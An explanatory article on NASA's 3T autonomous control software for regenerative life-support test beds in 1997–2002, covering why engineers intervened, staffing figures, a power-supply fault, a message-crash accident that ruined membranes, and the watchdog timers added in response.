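# Why Engineers Took Back Control from NASA's Autonomous Life-Support Software

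## The two test beds, their control software and the records they left

Regenerative life support equipment turns a crew's waste back into things they can use, such as oxygen from exhaled carbon dioxide or drinking water from wastewater. The space shuttle flew short missions and could carry all the air and water its crew needed, but a longer stay away from Earth requires either regular supply ships or recycling. Recycling systems need a lot of attention because their pumps, valves and heaters, and in some designs wheat plants and bacteria, have to stay in balance day and night.

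Between 1997 and 2002, engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston used AI control software to do much of the work of tending life-support equipment on two test beds. The AI consisted of planning programs and hand-written procedures and did not learn from data. In the gas transfer test, part of a 91-day crewed chamber test in 1997, the software moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between a chamber where four people lived and a chamber of wheat. In the water recovery test, which had no crew inside, it ran four linked water-cleaning subsystems. These were built up from 2000 and operated as a whole from January 2001 to April 2002.

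Engineers continued to intervene during both tests for four kinds of reasons: to maintain or rearrange hardware, to handle unforeseen failures, to follow changed test goals, and to deal with faults in the software or its computers. An intervention here is any occasion on which a person acts on the hardware or overrides, suspends or changes the software's control. The builders had expected some intervention. *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, by Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, describes their aim as freeing engineers from routine monitoring while keeping people on call for whatever the software could not handle.

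### From a wheat chamber to a water plant

The center's Crew and Thermal Systems Division developed the life-support hardware and ran the tests. A team in the Automation, Robotics and Simulation Division developed the control software. Several members of that team worked for the contractor Metrica.

Their collaboration began in 1995, when one man spent fifteen days in an airlock joined to a ten-foot-wide chamber full of wheat. The wheat absorbed his carbon dioxide and produced oxygen for him. The software only monitored the wheat's climate and nutrients and issued warnings.

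Two years later two men and two women lived for 91 days in a thirty-foot chamber. Machines recycled enough air for three people, and wheat recycled enough for one. *Biological and Physical-Chemical Life Support Systems Integration* (Edeen and Pickering, 1998) describes this as the first American test to combine biological and mechanical recycling of air, water and solid waste for a crew of four for that long. For part of the test an incinerator burned the crew's solid waste every fourth day, which used up stored oxygen and produced carbon dioxide for the wheat. The gas transfer software ran for 74 days, from 6 October to 19 December, and in an ordinary week needed six to eight hours of an engineer's time at the console.

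In the summer of 1999 the team moved on to water, starting with a single biological processor. Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery's *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* says this run lasted 450 days; Schreckenghost and Thronesbery's overview says twelve months. The programmers had always fitted their software to existing equipment, but now they sat in on the design meetings, though they did not always get what they asked for. At one meeting in the winter of 1999 the project manager chose cheap pumps that did not report their speed. The controls engineer would have to infer from water pressure whether a pump had responded to a command, and because one pressure sensor served eight tubes, this would take three to five minutes.

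Funding for the full water recovery test came in January 2000. Bacteria need one or two months to form working colonies, so the team started the first two subsystems in April and let their output run to the drain while the other two were under construction. All four were in place by December, and the complete test began in January 2001. The filter beds at the end of the line lasted so much longer than expected that the team cut them to a third of their size and started again in March. The test ended on 25 December 2001, but the equipment kept running until mid-April 2002 for a separate university study of antibiotics.

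### The four water subsystems

Most of the wastewater came from volunteers, who donated urine, shower water and hand-wash water. Staff added a prepared solution to stand in for the moisture in exhaled breath. Pickering, Wines and colleagues (2001) state in *Early Results of an Integrated Water Recovery System Test* that the goal was to produce drinkable water for at least six months with subsystems that could each work in microgravity. The builders also projected that the new system would use about 250 pounds of filters and other supplies a year, compared with roughly 3,000 pounds for the system NASA then planned for the International Space Station.

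Water went first to the biological processor, where bacteria in a packed bed consumed organic compounds. Other bacteria, in a bank of eight coiled tubes called the nitrifier, converted the ammonia. Here the software mainly adjusted the feed pump's speed to keep the water in a small tank, the gas-liquid separator, at mid-level.

The reverse-osmosis subsystem drew from that tank and forced the water at high pressure through membranes that held back dissolved salts. About 85% of the water came through clean enough for finishing, and the remaining 15% became brine.

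The air evaporation subsystem recovered water from the brine by soaking the brine into a wick, blowing hot air across the wick and condensing the moisture. The solids stayed on the wick, which staff had to replace after about 45 days.

In the last subsystem, post-processing, ion exchange beds removed the remaining traces of salts and ultraviolet lamps broke down the remaining organic compounds. If the treated water still contained too much organic carbon, the software sent it back to the feed tank.

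Together the four had more than 200 sensors, pumps, valves, lamps and heaters, according to *Augmenting Automated Control Software to Interact with Multiple Humans* (Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, 2004). Much of the control consisted of holding each reading at its setpoint, or target value, such as the mid-level mark in the separator or the oxygen concentration in the 1997 wheat chamber. If this failed and a reading left its permitted range, the software stopped equipment in an automatic shutdown. For example, if the pressure in one nitrifier tube was too high, the software stopped that tube's water and air pumps and issued a warning.

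The builders deliberately kept the links between subsystems loose, which limited how far a single shutdown could spread. If high pressure stopped the reverse-osmosis subsystem, nothing drew water from the biological processor, so the level in its separator rose and the feed pump slowed, eventually to zero. The evaporator ran out of brine and went to standby, and the post-processor did the same once water stopped reaching it. Each subsystem reacted only to its own inputs, but together these reactions idled the whole plant without human intervention.

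### How a command reached a valve

Both test beds used control software called 3T, for its three tiers, which came from robotics. In *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, Bonasso, Firby and colleagues describe earlier versions on robots that searched a laboratory for a person in a shirt of a given color or picked up trash from the floor. Those robots ran for a few hours at a time. A life-support plant stays in one place and runs for months, but its software must also choose actions, carry them out and check the results.

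The top tier is the planner, which works out what tasks are needed and when. Its largest role was in the gas transfer test, where it scheduled waste burning, planting and harvesting around the daily exchange of gases. In an example from *Adjustable Autonomy Testbed* (Malin and Schreckenghost, 2001), the planner issued a task to accumulate oxygen before a burn. The tiers below emptied a buffer tank, shut off the normal transfer and measured the pressure in the oxygen reservoir until the reservoir was full. They then reported to the planner that the task was complete.

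The sequencer, in the middle, picks and orders the steps of a task to fit current conditions. It uses a library of stored procedures, each of which can contain several methods for the same job. Each method is labeled with the conditions under which it applies, so the sequencer chooses one only when it executes the procedure.

The bottom tier, the skill manager, reads sensors and commands pumps, valves and heaters. The water recovery test had one skill manager for each subsystem, each on its own processor. The engineers mostly did the top tier's work themselves, because the four loosely linked subsystems needed little planning. They added an automatic scheduler only about halfway through the test, for one troublesome maintenance job.

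A purge of the reverse-osmosis subsystem shows how the lower tiers worked. In each cycle of about four and a half hours, the subsystem cleaned water, then concentrated what the membranes had rejected into brine, and then purged the brine to the evaporator. When a purge was due, the sequencer looked up the procedure for starting a new phase and selected the five-step method that applied when the required phase was a purge and the outlet valve was open to the post-processor.

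1. Start the feed pump at its normal speed.
2. Stop the recirculation pump.
3. Turn the outlet valve to its reject position, to relieve pressure downstream.
4. Turn the process valve to its purge position.
5. Turn the outlet valve to its tank position.

For the fourth step, the sequencer first checked the process valve's position. If the valve was already at purge, the sequencer moved on. Otherwise it activated a skill for turning the valve, and the skill manager raised the voltage on one of three output lines while keeping the other two low. When three input lines from the valve showed the purge position, usually after three or four seconds, the skill manager notified the sequencer, which switched the skill off and went to step five.

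If no confirmation arrived within a set time, the step failed. The sequencer could then try another method. When it had none left, it put the equipment into a safe state, a configuration of pumps, valves and heaters that does no damage while nobody is controlling them. Where the planner was in use, it could also draw up a new plan around the failure. All of this depends on feedback from the device, which the cheap nitrifier pumps could not supply directly because they had no speed signal.

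The sequencer first checked the valve's actual position rather than relying on a record of its own past commands. This mattered a good deal for people working alongside the software, because if an engineer had already turned the valve, the sequencer could continue from there.

Engineers could also enter commands at several levels. In the water recovery test they could operate a single valve, order a complete purge, or start and stop the automatic running of a whole subsystem. The builders called this kind of flexibility adjustable autonomy, the ability to change, while a system runs, how much it does by itself and how much people do. Schreckenghost (1999), in *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy*, lists the features that provided it in the gas transfer test, including an explicit manual or automatic setting, setpoints that users could change without stopping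 the software, and monitoring that continued under manual control.

### What the records hold

The best-known figure from the water recovery test comes from Bonasso and colleagues, who report that the software ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours, or 98.75%. Before the test they had proposed a goal of 95%, partly to get the water team used to the idea of leaving the plant alone.

The percentage is correct, but the figures around it are not quite consistent. The 6,768 hours equal 282 days, and 282 days before 25 December 2001 is the middle of March. The period is therefore very probably the restarted test, which would exclude the false start in January and the two-subsystem phase of 2000, when a failing power supply caused serious trouble. The builders also put average downtime at about six hours a month, but 84 lost hours over 282 days come to about nine a month. Six would be correct for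 fourteen months, roughly the time from February 2001, when the water team first allowed fully autonomous operation, to April 2002. Perhaps the builders divided the hours lost in one period by the months of another. Schreckenghost and colleagues give the same 98.75% for a twelve-month test between spring 2001 and spring 2002, which would be about 8,760 hours.

The meaning of "unattended" is a bigger problem. Bonasso's team treats the remaining hours as downtime, so the figure seems to measure how long the software kept running without someone stationed at the controls, not how long people left the equipment alone. A controls engineer checked the plant's data every six hours, weekends included, often over a dial-up connection from home or office, and was on call to drive to the laboratory. Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues (2004) recall in *Distributed Operations among Human-Agent Teams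 for Testing Crew Water Recovery Systems* that nothing paged the engineer when something broke during the earlier water tests, so someone had to notice. Laboratory staff also replaced wicks, calibrated sensors and cleared clogged tubes. On this reading, an hour in which a technician worked on a tube while the software ran would still count as unattended. It is also unclear how the 84 hours relate to the roughly twenty-five times that hardware failures halted the plant.

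The figure is still good evidence that the software ran with no staff on site. That had not happened in the earlier tests, because other equipment needed people there around the clock. In January 2001 the water team's manager still wanted a member of the test team present overnight and on weekends, but from February staff went home and left the software running the system unattended.

The logs are the most detailed records of the interventions. Each skill manager broadcast its sensor readings and commands every fifteen seconds, but the data logs normally kept only one set of values every five minutes, to limit their size. That was enough for a plant whose events took hours, but it missed many of the reverse-osmosis sloughs, which reversed the flow to clear deposits from the membranes and took four minutes or less. (Staff also used "slough" for stripping bacterial film from the nitrifier tubes.)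 The programmers eventually wrote a detector that caught these sloughs in the fifteen-second broadcasts and added a yes-or-no flag to the data log. A separate tracking log recorded the procedures the sequencer ran, and engineers regularly used it to find the causes of faults.

Neither log recorded manual actions well. Most hand-operated devices had no sensors, as Martin and colleagues point out, so turning a manual valve would show up only through its effect on nearby pressure or flow. During the water recovery test, team members commonly told one another about manual actions by telephone and email, so the data log might show a drop in pressure whose explanation was in a colleague's email.

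Staffing hours are available for the gas transfer test. For the water recovery test, the builders describe a duty roster but do not total the hours. They count only some of the interventions, namely the hardware halts and five or six losses of power, and do not sort the full set by cause. It is therefore impossible to say firmly which of the four reasons was the most common or how much of the engineers' time each one took.

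The reasons engineers took over come mostly from retrospective papers by the people who wrote the software, who had an interest in its success. Bonasso's team calls the result a resounding success for applied AI, but the same paper describes dead bacterial colonies, ruined membranes and memory leaks in all the software the team had installed, so it is not purely promotional. The 1997 results also have some outside support. *Intelligent Control of Product Gas Transfer for Air Revitalization* (Schreckenghost, Edeen and colleagues, 1998) credits 3T with significantly reducing the test engineers' workload, and Edeen also wrote up the whole crewed test with Pickering. The hardware side published its own account of the water recovery test, *Integrated Water Recovery System Test* (Campbell, Finger and colleagues, 2003), which summarizes how the subsystems performed. That paper is about the equipment,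 though, and the detailed accounts of why a person took over from the software come from the software's builders.

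## The 1997 gas transfer test: calibration, crew safety and surprises

On an ordinary day of the gas transfer test, the software sent the crew's carbon dioxide to the wheat chamber and the wheat's oxygen back to the crew. Kortenkamp, Schreckenghost and Bonasso (1998), in *Three NASA Application Domains for Integrated Planning, Scheduling and Execution*, date the crewed test to September. The four crew members had therefore probably been inside for more than two weeks when the software took over on 6 October.

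The engineers installed 3T one tier at a time, beginning with the skill manager. Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues explain in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (1998) that a person could stand in for any tier. Until the sequencer was ready, for example, an engineer could choose a task's steps and send them to the skill manager.

The team planted the wheat in four stages, 16 to 24 days apart, to keep its oxygen output fairly even as one batch ripened and another sprouted. Edeen and Pickering report that the crew received the harvest as flour and baked bread with it.

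Burning the crew's solid waste complicated the exchange of gases. The incinerator consumed oxygen much faster than people do, so for about a day before each burn the software stored the wheat's oxygen instead of sending it to the crew. The incinerator drew air from an airlock and vented its exhaust back into it. During a burn, the software held the airlock's oxygen at a level set for incineration, and carbon dioxide from the exhaust then replaced the crew's as the wheat's supply. The team also had a pressurized bottle of carbon dioxide, and the software chose the best available source.

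The team also needed the airlock for germinating seed, planting and harvesting, so the planner had to keep burns and crop work from overlapping. It did this well enough to run the test, but Kortenkamp's team concluded that its plans were too coarse and that future versions would need more exact start and stop times.

### Hours at the console

In earlier chamber tests, engineers staffed the life-support console for two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. They watched the readings continuously and often adjusted control settings by hand. Schreckenghost and colleagues report that in the gas transfer test, engineers ordinarily spent six to eight hours a week on this work, plus six hours for each burn and three for each planting and harvest. A burn every four days adds an average of ten and a half hours a week.

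| Work | Hours each time | How often | Average hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary console support | | Through the week | 6 to 8 |
| Waste incineration | 6 | Every 4 days | 10.5 |
| Planting and harvest | 3 | Every 16 to 24 days | About 1 |
| Total with incineration | | | About 18 to 20 |
| Total without incineration | | | About 7 to 9 |

The software therefore cut console time by more than 80% in weeks with incineration and by more than 90% in the others. Incineration took place during only part of the test, but even if it had continued for all 74 days, console time would have totaled about 200 hours, compared with nearly 1,200 at two shifts a day.

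The real saving was probably somewhat smaller. The older figure appears to cover a whole life-support console, while the newer one covers only gas transfer. People also still staffed the control room around the clock. The gas transfer software sounded its alarms there, and the test rules allowed monitoring and commands only from that room. A control engineer working elsewhere had to stop work three or four times a day to check the system. According to Dorais and colleagues, the four crew members also spent roughly an hour and a half each day on maintenance and repair, with help from engineers on the ground.

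Most of the counted hours went to scheduled work. Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues write in *Human-Agent Teams for Extended Control Operations in Space* that the six to eight hours a week went to calibrating sensors and archiving data logs. Malin and Schreckenghost also name calibration, along with incineration, planting and harvesting, as the tasks that kept a person involved.

Engineers must also have spent time adjusting the control strategies and dealing with failures, which these figures don't list separately. If these tasks took half of the six to eight hours, scheduled work would still have made up about four fifths of the console time in a week with burns, but only a little over half in a week without them.

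The builders had described the division of labor differently. *Intelligent Control of Life Support Systems for Space Habitats* (Schreckenghost, Ryan and colleagues, 1998) says that the software handled normal operation and expected anomalies, and that the crew intervened only in exceptional or novel situations. *Human Interaction Challenges for Intelligent Environmental Control Software* (Thronesbery and Schreckenghost, 1998) calls this approach management by exception. That may be a fair description of the crew's part in gas transfer. But for the engineers outside, exceptions took up less than half of the time, and most of the rest went to recurring jobs that still needed a person.

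### Burn days and data logs

Each burn took a lot of an engineer's time, partly because the incinerator had its own control program, which staff shut down between burns. Every fourth day an engineer had to restart the program and reconfigure the data interfaces before the incinerator's readings came through. The planner could schedule the burn, and the lower tiers could store the oxygen for it, but none of them could set up this data connection.

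An engineer also had to transfer the data logs by hand three times a week, because the custom interfaces linking the control computers to the central archive could not move them automatically.

Schreckenghost's team lists carrying files between machines and reconnecting the incinerator before each burn among the tasks that "are not easy to automate." Neither job seems to have required much judgment. They were more likely hard to automate because the programmers had to fit 3T to existing computers and programs. In their 1998 paper on air revitalization, Schreckenghost and colleagues credit 3T with integrating easily with the different data systems around it. That may be true of the live readings it used for control, but someone still had to do these two jobs by hand.

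### Taking a sensor out of the loop

Schreckenghost listed four situations in which people had needed to start a manual intervention during the test:

- uncontrollable events and novel operations
- unavailable instruments
- safety
- tactics that the user preferred

The 1999 list comes without examples, but most of the incidents that the team described in other papers fit one of its headings.

Sensors needed calibration regularly, and each was unavailable while someone calibrated it. The work was manual, and engineers found it hard to tell when a sensor would need it, so calibration was poorly suited to the planner's schedule.

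Calibration could also give the software misleading readings. Technicians usually check a gas sensor by exposing it to gases of known composition, so its readings temporarily reflect those gases rather than the air in the chamber. Schreckenghost and colleagues describe what could happen if the software kept using an oxygen sensor's readings during calibration.

1. The oxygen in the chamber is at an acceptable level, and the concentrator, the machine that extracts oxygen, is off.
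2. An engineer begins the calibration, and the sensor sends high readings. The oxygen in the chamber has not changed.
3. The software compares the readings with the setpoint and starts the concentrator to remove the apparent excess.
4. The concentrator removes oxygen that is not in excess. The readings stay high, because they no longer depend on the chamber's air, so the concentrator keeps running.
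5. The real concentration falls below the acceptable level.

In this sequence, the sensor correctly measures the gas the engineer gave it, and the software responds correctly to the reading. But automatic control only works if the sensor registers the effect of each action the software takes, and during calibration it doesn't. A low-oxygen warning that relied on the same sensor would also fail to sound.

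The engineer could prevent the error by taking the sensor out of the control loop before starting the calibration. The rest of the software kept running and adapted its control to the missing sensor. Software can do this by, for example, switching to another instrument. Kortenkamp's team included redundant or alternative oxygen instruments among the requirements for such a system, and the gas transfer software let users specify which instruments they preferred. After the calibration, the engineer could return the sensor to service.

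The protection therefore depended on a person remembering the order of the steps. The builders present the case as an error to avoid and do not report that it happened. They do not name the chamber, but it was presumably the wheat chamber, since that is where the software extracted oxygen. The error would be more serious in a chamber where people live. Kortenkamp and colleagues point out that too little oxygen harms the occupants and too much is a fire hazard. If the software were adding oxygen to such a chamber, a falsely low reading could lead it to add too much and raise the risk of fire.

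The system had no suitable sensor for some measurements. Staff obtained these from laboratory analyses, and the software displayed a request when it needed a result. These requests fall outside Schreckenghost's list, which covers only interventions that a user began. They still reflect the same problem with instruments, because the software could not continue on its own readings alone.

### People in the wheat chamber

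The clearest safety issue was carbon dioxide. Wheat grows well in air enriched with the gas, but high concentrations are dangerous to people. The software normally injected carbon dioxide into the wheat chamber whenever the level fell too far below the setpoint, but it was not to do so while anyone was inside.

The design included an interlock that blocked the injection of carbon dioxide into the wheat chamber while people were inside, much as a microwave oven's interlock keeps it from running with the door open.

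The crew lived in a separate sealed chamber, so the people at risk were presumably staff who went in to plant, harvest or repair equipment. Each planting and harvest took about three hours of console time, so the wheat might have had to go roughly that long without injected carbon dioxide. Wheat takes weeks to ripen and could probably tolerate that easily, and the workers also exhaled some carbon dioxide.

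The published descriptions differ on how much the interlock stopped. Schreckenghost's 1999 paper describes interlocks that suspended "all control for safety reasons." The later overview by Schreckenghost's team gives carbon dioxide injection as its only example, and says that suspensions could cover anything from a single procedure to an entire subsystem. The test may have used both kinds. The overview lists this example among cases in which engineers suspended automatic control, which suggests that a person, not a sensor detecting someone in the chamber, set the interlock. If so, it relied on human discipline, as calibration did.

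Injecting carbon dioxide at a low reading was the right response when the chamber was empty, so this intervention did not correct a mistake by the software. The software could not tell from the reading alone that someone had walked in, and it needed that information from the people entering the chamber.

### Trying other tactics

In these papers, a strategy is a decision about how to share limited resources, such as when to start saving oxygen for a burn. A tactic is a way of directing the flow of gas to carry out the strategy. The planner handled strategies and the sequencer handled tactics, but engineers sometimes wanted to try a tactic that the sequencer did not have.

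Dorais and colleagues report that an engineer could turn off automatic control of either oxygen or carbon dioxide transfer, leave the other running automatically, and rearrange the gas flow manually. The engineer's commands still passed through the control software, which did not overwrite them while manual control was active. After the trial, the engineer switched that transfer back to automatic control.

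Adjusting a setpoint or an alarm limit did not require a handover, and even a small adjustment could have a large effect. Kortenkamp and colleagues give the example of a large living chamber, which holds so much air that lowering its oxygen setpoint slightly frees oxygen for other uses over an extended period.

The term "user-preferred" makes these tactics sound more optional than they were. Schreckenghost's team explains that nobody had run biological air recycling under automatic control for so long, so the engineers had to tune the control strategies throughout the test. They did this by suspending the automatic strategy and entering revised actions manually. Some of these trials may have reflected an engineer's taste, but others were probably attempts to find out what the software should have been doing, which makes them part of its development as much as its operation.

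The published accounts make it hard to judge how often this happened or how much the trials improved gas exchange. Dorais and colleagues explain what an engineer could do but do not describe a particular trial or its result.

### Lost wheat and a reversed signal

Some of the wheat died from nutrient leaching, in which water carries away dissolved nutrients. Staff planted extra crops and adjusted the nutrient balance by hand. The loss best fits Schreckenghost's remaining heading, uncontrollable events and novel operations.

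The gas transfer software could not have fixed the plants' nutrient problem, because it controlled the chamber's oxygen and carbon dioxide equipment. It could respond to some of the consequences. Fewer healthy plants would produce less oxygen and absorb less carbon dioxide, so the software could extract less oxygen and inject less carbon dioxide. That would keep the concentrations near their setpoints but would not restore the lost production, and new wheat takes weeks to grow. The extra plantings may also have needed airlock time that the planner had allotted to something else.

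Schreckenghost's team concluded from such cases that living systems are more sensitive to their surroundings than machines that recycle air by physical and chemical means, and more likely to behave in ways that require a person to intervene. The team does not say how much wheat died or how long the recovery took, so the practical consequences are unclear.

Another surprise was a flow controller that someone had mistakenly installed with its signals reversed, so that a 1 stopped the flow and a 0 started it. A program written for the usual convention would have shut off the gas when it should have supplied it, and vice versa.

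The team saved the expense of reinstalling the controller by having the programmers write a control procedure that allowed for the reversal. This was easier in 3T than it might have been elsewhere because, as Bonasso and colleagues note, programmers can add or replace a procedure while the sequencer is running. The repair counts as an intervention because people changed the software's control to cope with the hardware. The software could then operate the device without further help.

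The workaround left the controller installed incorrectly and corrected for the error only in a procedure. If an engineer had bypassed that procedure and sent the controller a 1 to start the gas flowing, the flow would have stopped. The procedure would also have become wrong if a technician had later reinstalled the controller correctly. The workaround was reasonable for a test lasting a few months, as long as everyone who might operate the controller knew about it.

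Prior testing would not necessarily have caught the reversal. Malin, Fleming and Hatfield (1998) describe in *Interactive Simulation-Based Testing of Product Gas Transfer Integrated Monitoring and Control Software* how they checked the sequencer against a simulation of the chambers, the incinerator, and the pumps, tanks and concentrators that moved gas between them. Such a simulation can reveal procedures that interact badly. But if its flow controller follows the intended design, it will respond correctly to a 1 and the procedure will pass, so only a check on the installed device would expose the error.

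The crewed test also produced a surprise outside the gas system. The team learned that residual iodine in the drinking water was unhealthy for the crew, so staff added an ion exchange bed to remove it from the water used for drinking and food preparation. The gas transfer software was not involved. Even a controller that worked well could not have made this change alone, because the team had to set a different standard for the water and then install new equipment to meet it.

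Schreckenghost's four headings cover the wheat, the sensors, the carbon dioxide and the trials of new tactics. They fit the reversed controller less well, because the device was available and the team solved the problem by changing a program. They also leave out failures of the control system itself. Schreckenghost and colleagues report computer hardware failures, network problems and data collection faults from their two life-support projects, but don't say which occurred in 1997.

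## When the controller failed: a power supply, corrupted messages and safe states

Some of the worst damage in the water recovery test began in the control system at night, when nobody was in the laboratory. Bonasso and colleagues trace it to a failing power supply in 2000 and corrupted data packets in the full test that followed. The engineers stopped using the software to control the equipment for weeks in 2000, but in 2001 they kept it in control and changed what the equipment did when part of the software stopped.

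### Bacteria that died overnight

In spring 2000, only the biological processor and the reverse-osmosis subsystem were running. The bacteria could survive for five or six hours without circulating feed water. The last check of the day was at about 11 p.m., and laboratory staff came in five or six hours later. If a pump stopped soon after the last check, it would stay off for about as long as the bacteria could survive without circulation.

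The power supply for the rack of computers controlling the biological processor began to fail. It worked most of the time, but now and then the rack's processors reset, as if switched off and on again. Each reset dropped the pump speeds to zero and cut off the feed water. After the first overnight reset, staff arrived to find the colonies destroyed. Growing new ones took two weeks instead of the usual one or two months, possibly because some of the bacterial film had survived.

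The team then assigned people to watch the control system around the clock, which takes at least 168 hours of staff time a week.

The cause was hard to find because the fault came and went. Engineers could easily detect and repair failed disks and memory problems. With this fault, however, the software ran normally for days after a reset and restart, so they could not tell whether the problem lay in the programs or the computers.

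When the resets became more frequent over a weekend, the water team took both subsystems "off controls" and ran them by hand. Pumps and valves stayed where staff set them, with no automatic correction. The staff must have bypassed the failing rack somehow, or the next reset would have stopped the pumps again.

### Was the hardware really safer than the software?

The water team reasoned that the water equipment was far less likely to break down than the controls were to fail catastrophically. Under software control, a reset could kill the bacteria. Manual control removed that risk, but without the software to shut down a faulty pump, the person on duty had to notice any broken equipment.

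Figures from the whole test suggest the team was right at the time. Hardware failures halted the plant about twenty-five times over a year, or roughly once every two weeks, and the resets had become much more frequent than that. The comparison is rough because the hardware figure seems to describe mainly the complete plant. But with two subsystems instead of four, the plant had fewer parts to break in spring 2000, so hardware failures were probably even rarer then.

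Manual control may have carried a risk that the team did not consider. In *System Engineering and Integration of Controls for Advanced Life Support*, Overland, Hoo and Ciskowski modeled the same two types of reactor mathematically and checked the models against similar equipment at Texas Tech University. The packed bed was stable in open loop, meaning that a small disturbance in the bacteria or their food died away when the controls were left at fixed settings. The tubular reactor, the type used for the nitrifier, was unstable, so a small disturbance would grow unless something corrected it.

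The software may not have kept the nitrifier's biology much more stable than manual control did. Overland and colleagues reviewed the earlier control work, citing the paper by Bonasso's team, and concluded that it had controlled the test equipment and not the process. 3T kept a tank at the right level and stopped a pump when the pressure was too high, but it did not regulate the bacteria's chemistry. The staff therefore probably gave up little biological stability when they switched to manual control, and Bonasso's team reports no such trouble during that period.

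Replacing the power supply changed how often control faults occurred relative to hardware failures. In the later test, the most serious recurring control fault appeared about every six weeks, while hardware failures halted the plant about every two weeks. These rates made software that could detect broken hardware worth having, though nobody could have known them in 2000.

After the repair, the water team waited two weeks before returning the subsystems to software control. That was a sensible precaution if the rack was running in the meantime. If the old fault had still been causing random resets, four days apart on average, the chance of two weeks without one would have been only about 3%.

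The round-the-clock shifts continued until the software detected a failed nitrifier pump, apparently two weeks after resuming control.

When the software detected a pump failure, the water team saw that it could catch the kind of breakdown they had been relying on people to notice. This seems to have mattered more to them than the repair, even though one detection gave almost no indication of whether the computers would reset again.

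Bonasso's team concluded from the episode that automation must last longer than the hardware it controls. Their own control system did not meet that standard, because they had to replace almost every computer in it during the test.

### Leaving the laboratory at night

The question of overnight staffing came up again in January 2001, when all four subsystems went into test. The control team's goal of 95% unattended operation would have allowed just over eight attended hours a week, whereas covering every hour outside a forty-hour working week takes 128 hours.

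Schreckenghost and colleagues thought their plan to supervise the plant from offices was too radical for people to accept quickly, so they set out to prove routine automation first. Such caution was common in spaceflight. Pell and Penix of NASA's Ames Research Center observe that autonomous software mostly seemed an unacceptable risk and did not fly.

The water team's manager reduced staffing in stages. For the first two weeks, the control engineers could monitor the plant remotely during the working week, but staff still worked nights and weekends. The water team dropped those shifts at the end of the month and never brought them back.

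Bonasso's team does not say what settled the matter. The obvious reason would be a month without a serious failure, but that was weaker evidence than it may have seemed. A fault that appears every six weeks can easily be absent for a month. The night staff could also have hidden a problem by restarting a stopped program before the stoppage did any harm.

### How one bad packet ruined the membranes

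The parts of 3T exchanged data through a message server, a program that passed each message to the programs that needed it. About every six weeks, a random faulty packet set off the following sequence.

1. The bad data caused the sequencer to fail, and it stopped reading its messages.
2. The unread messages piled up in the server.
3. After about an hour the server crashed, along with every program connected to it, including the skill managers and the programs that displayed and logged data.
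4. The circuit boards that passed commands to the equipment kept the last values they had received. Pumps went on running at their last speed, and valves stayed where they were.

The displays were little help during the first hour because they took their readings directly from the skill managers, and their main alarm was for a lost data connection. An engineer checking from home then would probably have seen fresh readings even though the sequencer had already stopped.

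On two occasions the last settings caused serious damage. In one case, the evaporator's condensate pump was on when the software failed. The sequencer would normally have turned it off, but the pump kept running, emptied its tank and began pushing air into the ion exchange beds. Staff had to shut the equipment down and repack the beds by hand.

The other accident began at the separator, the small tank between the biological processor and the reverse-osmosis subsystem. The software had been adjusting the water level and was running the feed pump more slowly than usual. The reverse-osmosis pump kept drawing at its normal rate until the separator was dry. The pump then pulled in air and forced it into the membranes at high pressure, ruining them.

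Neither pump had received a wrong command. Slowing the feed pump is the right way to lower a water level that is too high, as long as something speeds the pump up again later. If it stays slow, the tank loses water at a rate equal to the outflow minus the inflow. A shortfall of ten milliliters a minute, for instance, would drain two liters in a little over three hours. If the software had failed while raising the level, the feed pump would have kept running fast and the separator would have tended to overfill.

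This is why the last command is not a safe state. It suits the conditions when the software sends it, but those conditions then change, partly because of the command itself.

The plant did have protection against an empty separator. Malin, Flores and colleagues explain in *Using CONFIG for Simulation of Operation of Water Recovery Subsystems* that the software shut down the biological processor if the separator's level got too high or too low. When they connected the actual control software to a simulated processor, the software shut it down correctly in both cases. But the sequencer carried out this shutdown, so the protection stopped working when the sequencer did, which is why the accident happened.

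Bonasso's team recalls that the packet fault "inevitably" occurred between the last evening check and the arrival of staff about six hours later. A random fault would fall in that period only about a quarter of the time. Daytime faults probably happened too, but they would have been easy to forget because staff were there to restart the sequencer within the hour.

The ion exchange accident cannot have happened before December 2000, when the last two subsystems came online, and the engineers had a remedy in place soon after the test restarted in March. At one fault every six weeks, only two or three would have occurred in that time. If the membrane accident happened in the same months, most of those faults caused damage, probably after the night staff had stopped coming in.

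This time, the water team kept the plant under software control and did not bring back the night shifts. One likely reason is that the engineers could explain what had happened and had a specific remedy. The damage was also easier to repair, because staff could repack a bed or fit a new membrane without waiting weeks for bacteria to grow.

### When the equipment stopped and the software did not

The plant handled an equipment shutdown much better than a software failure. When high pressure stopped the reverse-osmosis subsystem, the other three gradually went into standby. The evaporator kept the post-processor running by pumping it condensate until the condensate tank was empty.

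This orderly stop still depended on working software in each subsystem. For example, as the separator filled, the software had to slow the feed pump to a halt. In the membrane accident, the separator was emptying, and the software that should have responded had crashed. The loose links between subsystems limited the effects of a stopped pump but did not protect against one that kept running without supervision.

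The plant could also stay in standby safely for only some hours, not days. Stopping the feed pump kept the separator from overflowing, but it also cut off new food to the bacteria. Before planned work such as replacing a wick, staff could tell the software that a subsystem would be unavailable, so that the others redirected their water instead of running out of it.

### Watchdog timers

To handle the message fault, the engineers added a watchdog timer to each skill manager. The timer tracked the time since the skill manager had last received a message from the sequencer. If more than five minutes passed, the skill manager put its subsystem into a safe state.

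The safe state differed between subsystems. For the evaporator, the skill manager turned off the heaters and the condensate pump. For the biological processor, it switched the plumbing to a stand-alone arrangement and turned off the feed pump and the effluent pump, which removes treated water. Each measure would have interrupted the earlier accident in its subsystem, because the condensate pump could no longer push air into the beds, and the reverse-osmosis pump could no longer empty the separator once the processor stood alone.

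The remedy worked because the message server took about an hour to crash, so after five minutes the skill managers were still running and could command the equipment. If the server later crashed and stopped them too, the circuit boards would again keep the last command, which by then was the safe state.

Five minutes was probably a compromise. With a much shorter limit, a brief network delay could have idled the plant, and restarting was slow because the evaporator's heaters alone needed five minutes to warm the air. But a tank might have run dry before a much longer timer expired.

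The engineers also had the biological processor's skill manager send a warning to users' displays when it lost contact with the sequencer. Users could see how long the two tiers had been disconnected and look up the time of the failure in an error log. Before this change, the readings had looked normal even though the sequencer had stopped.

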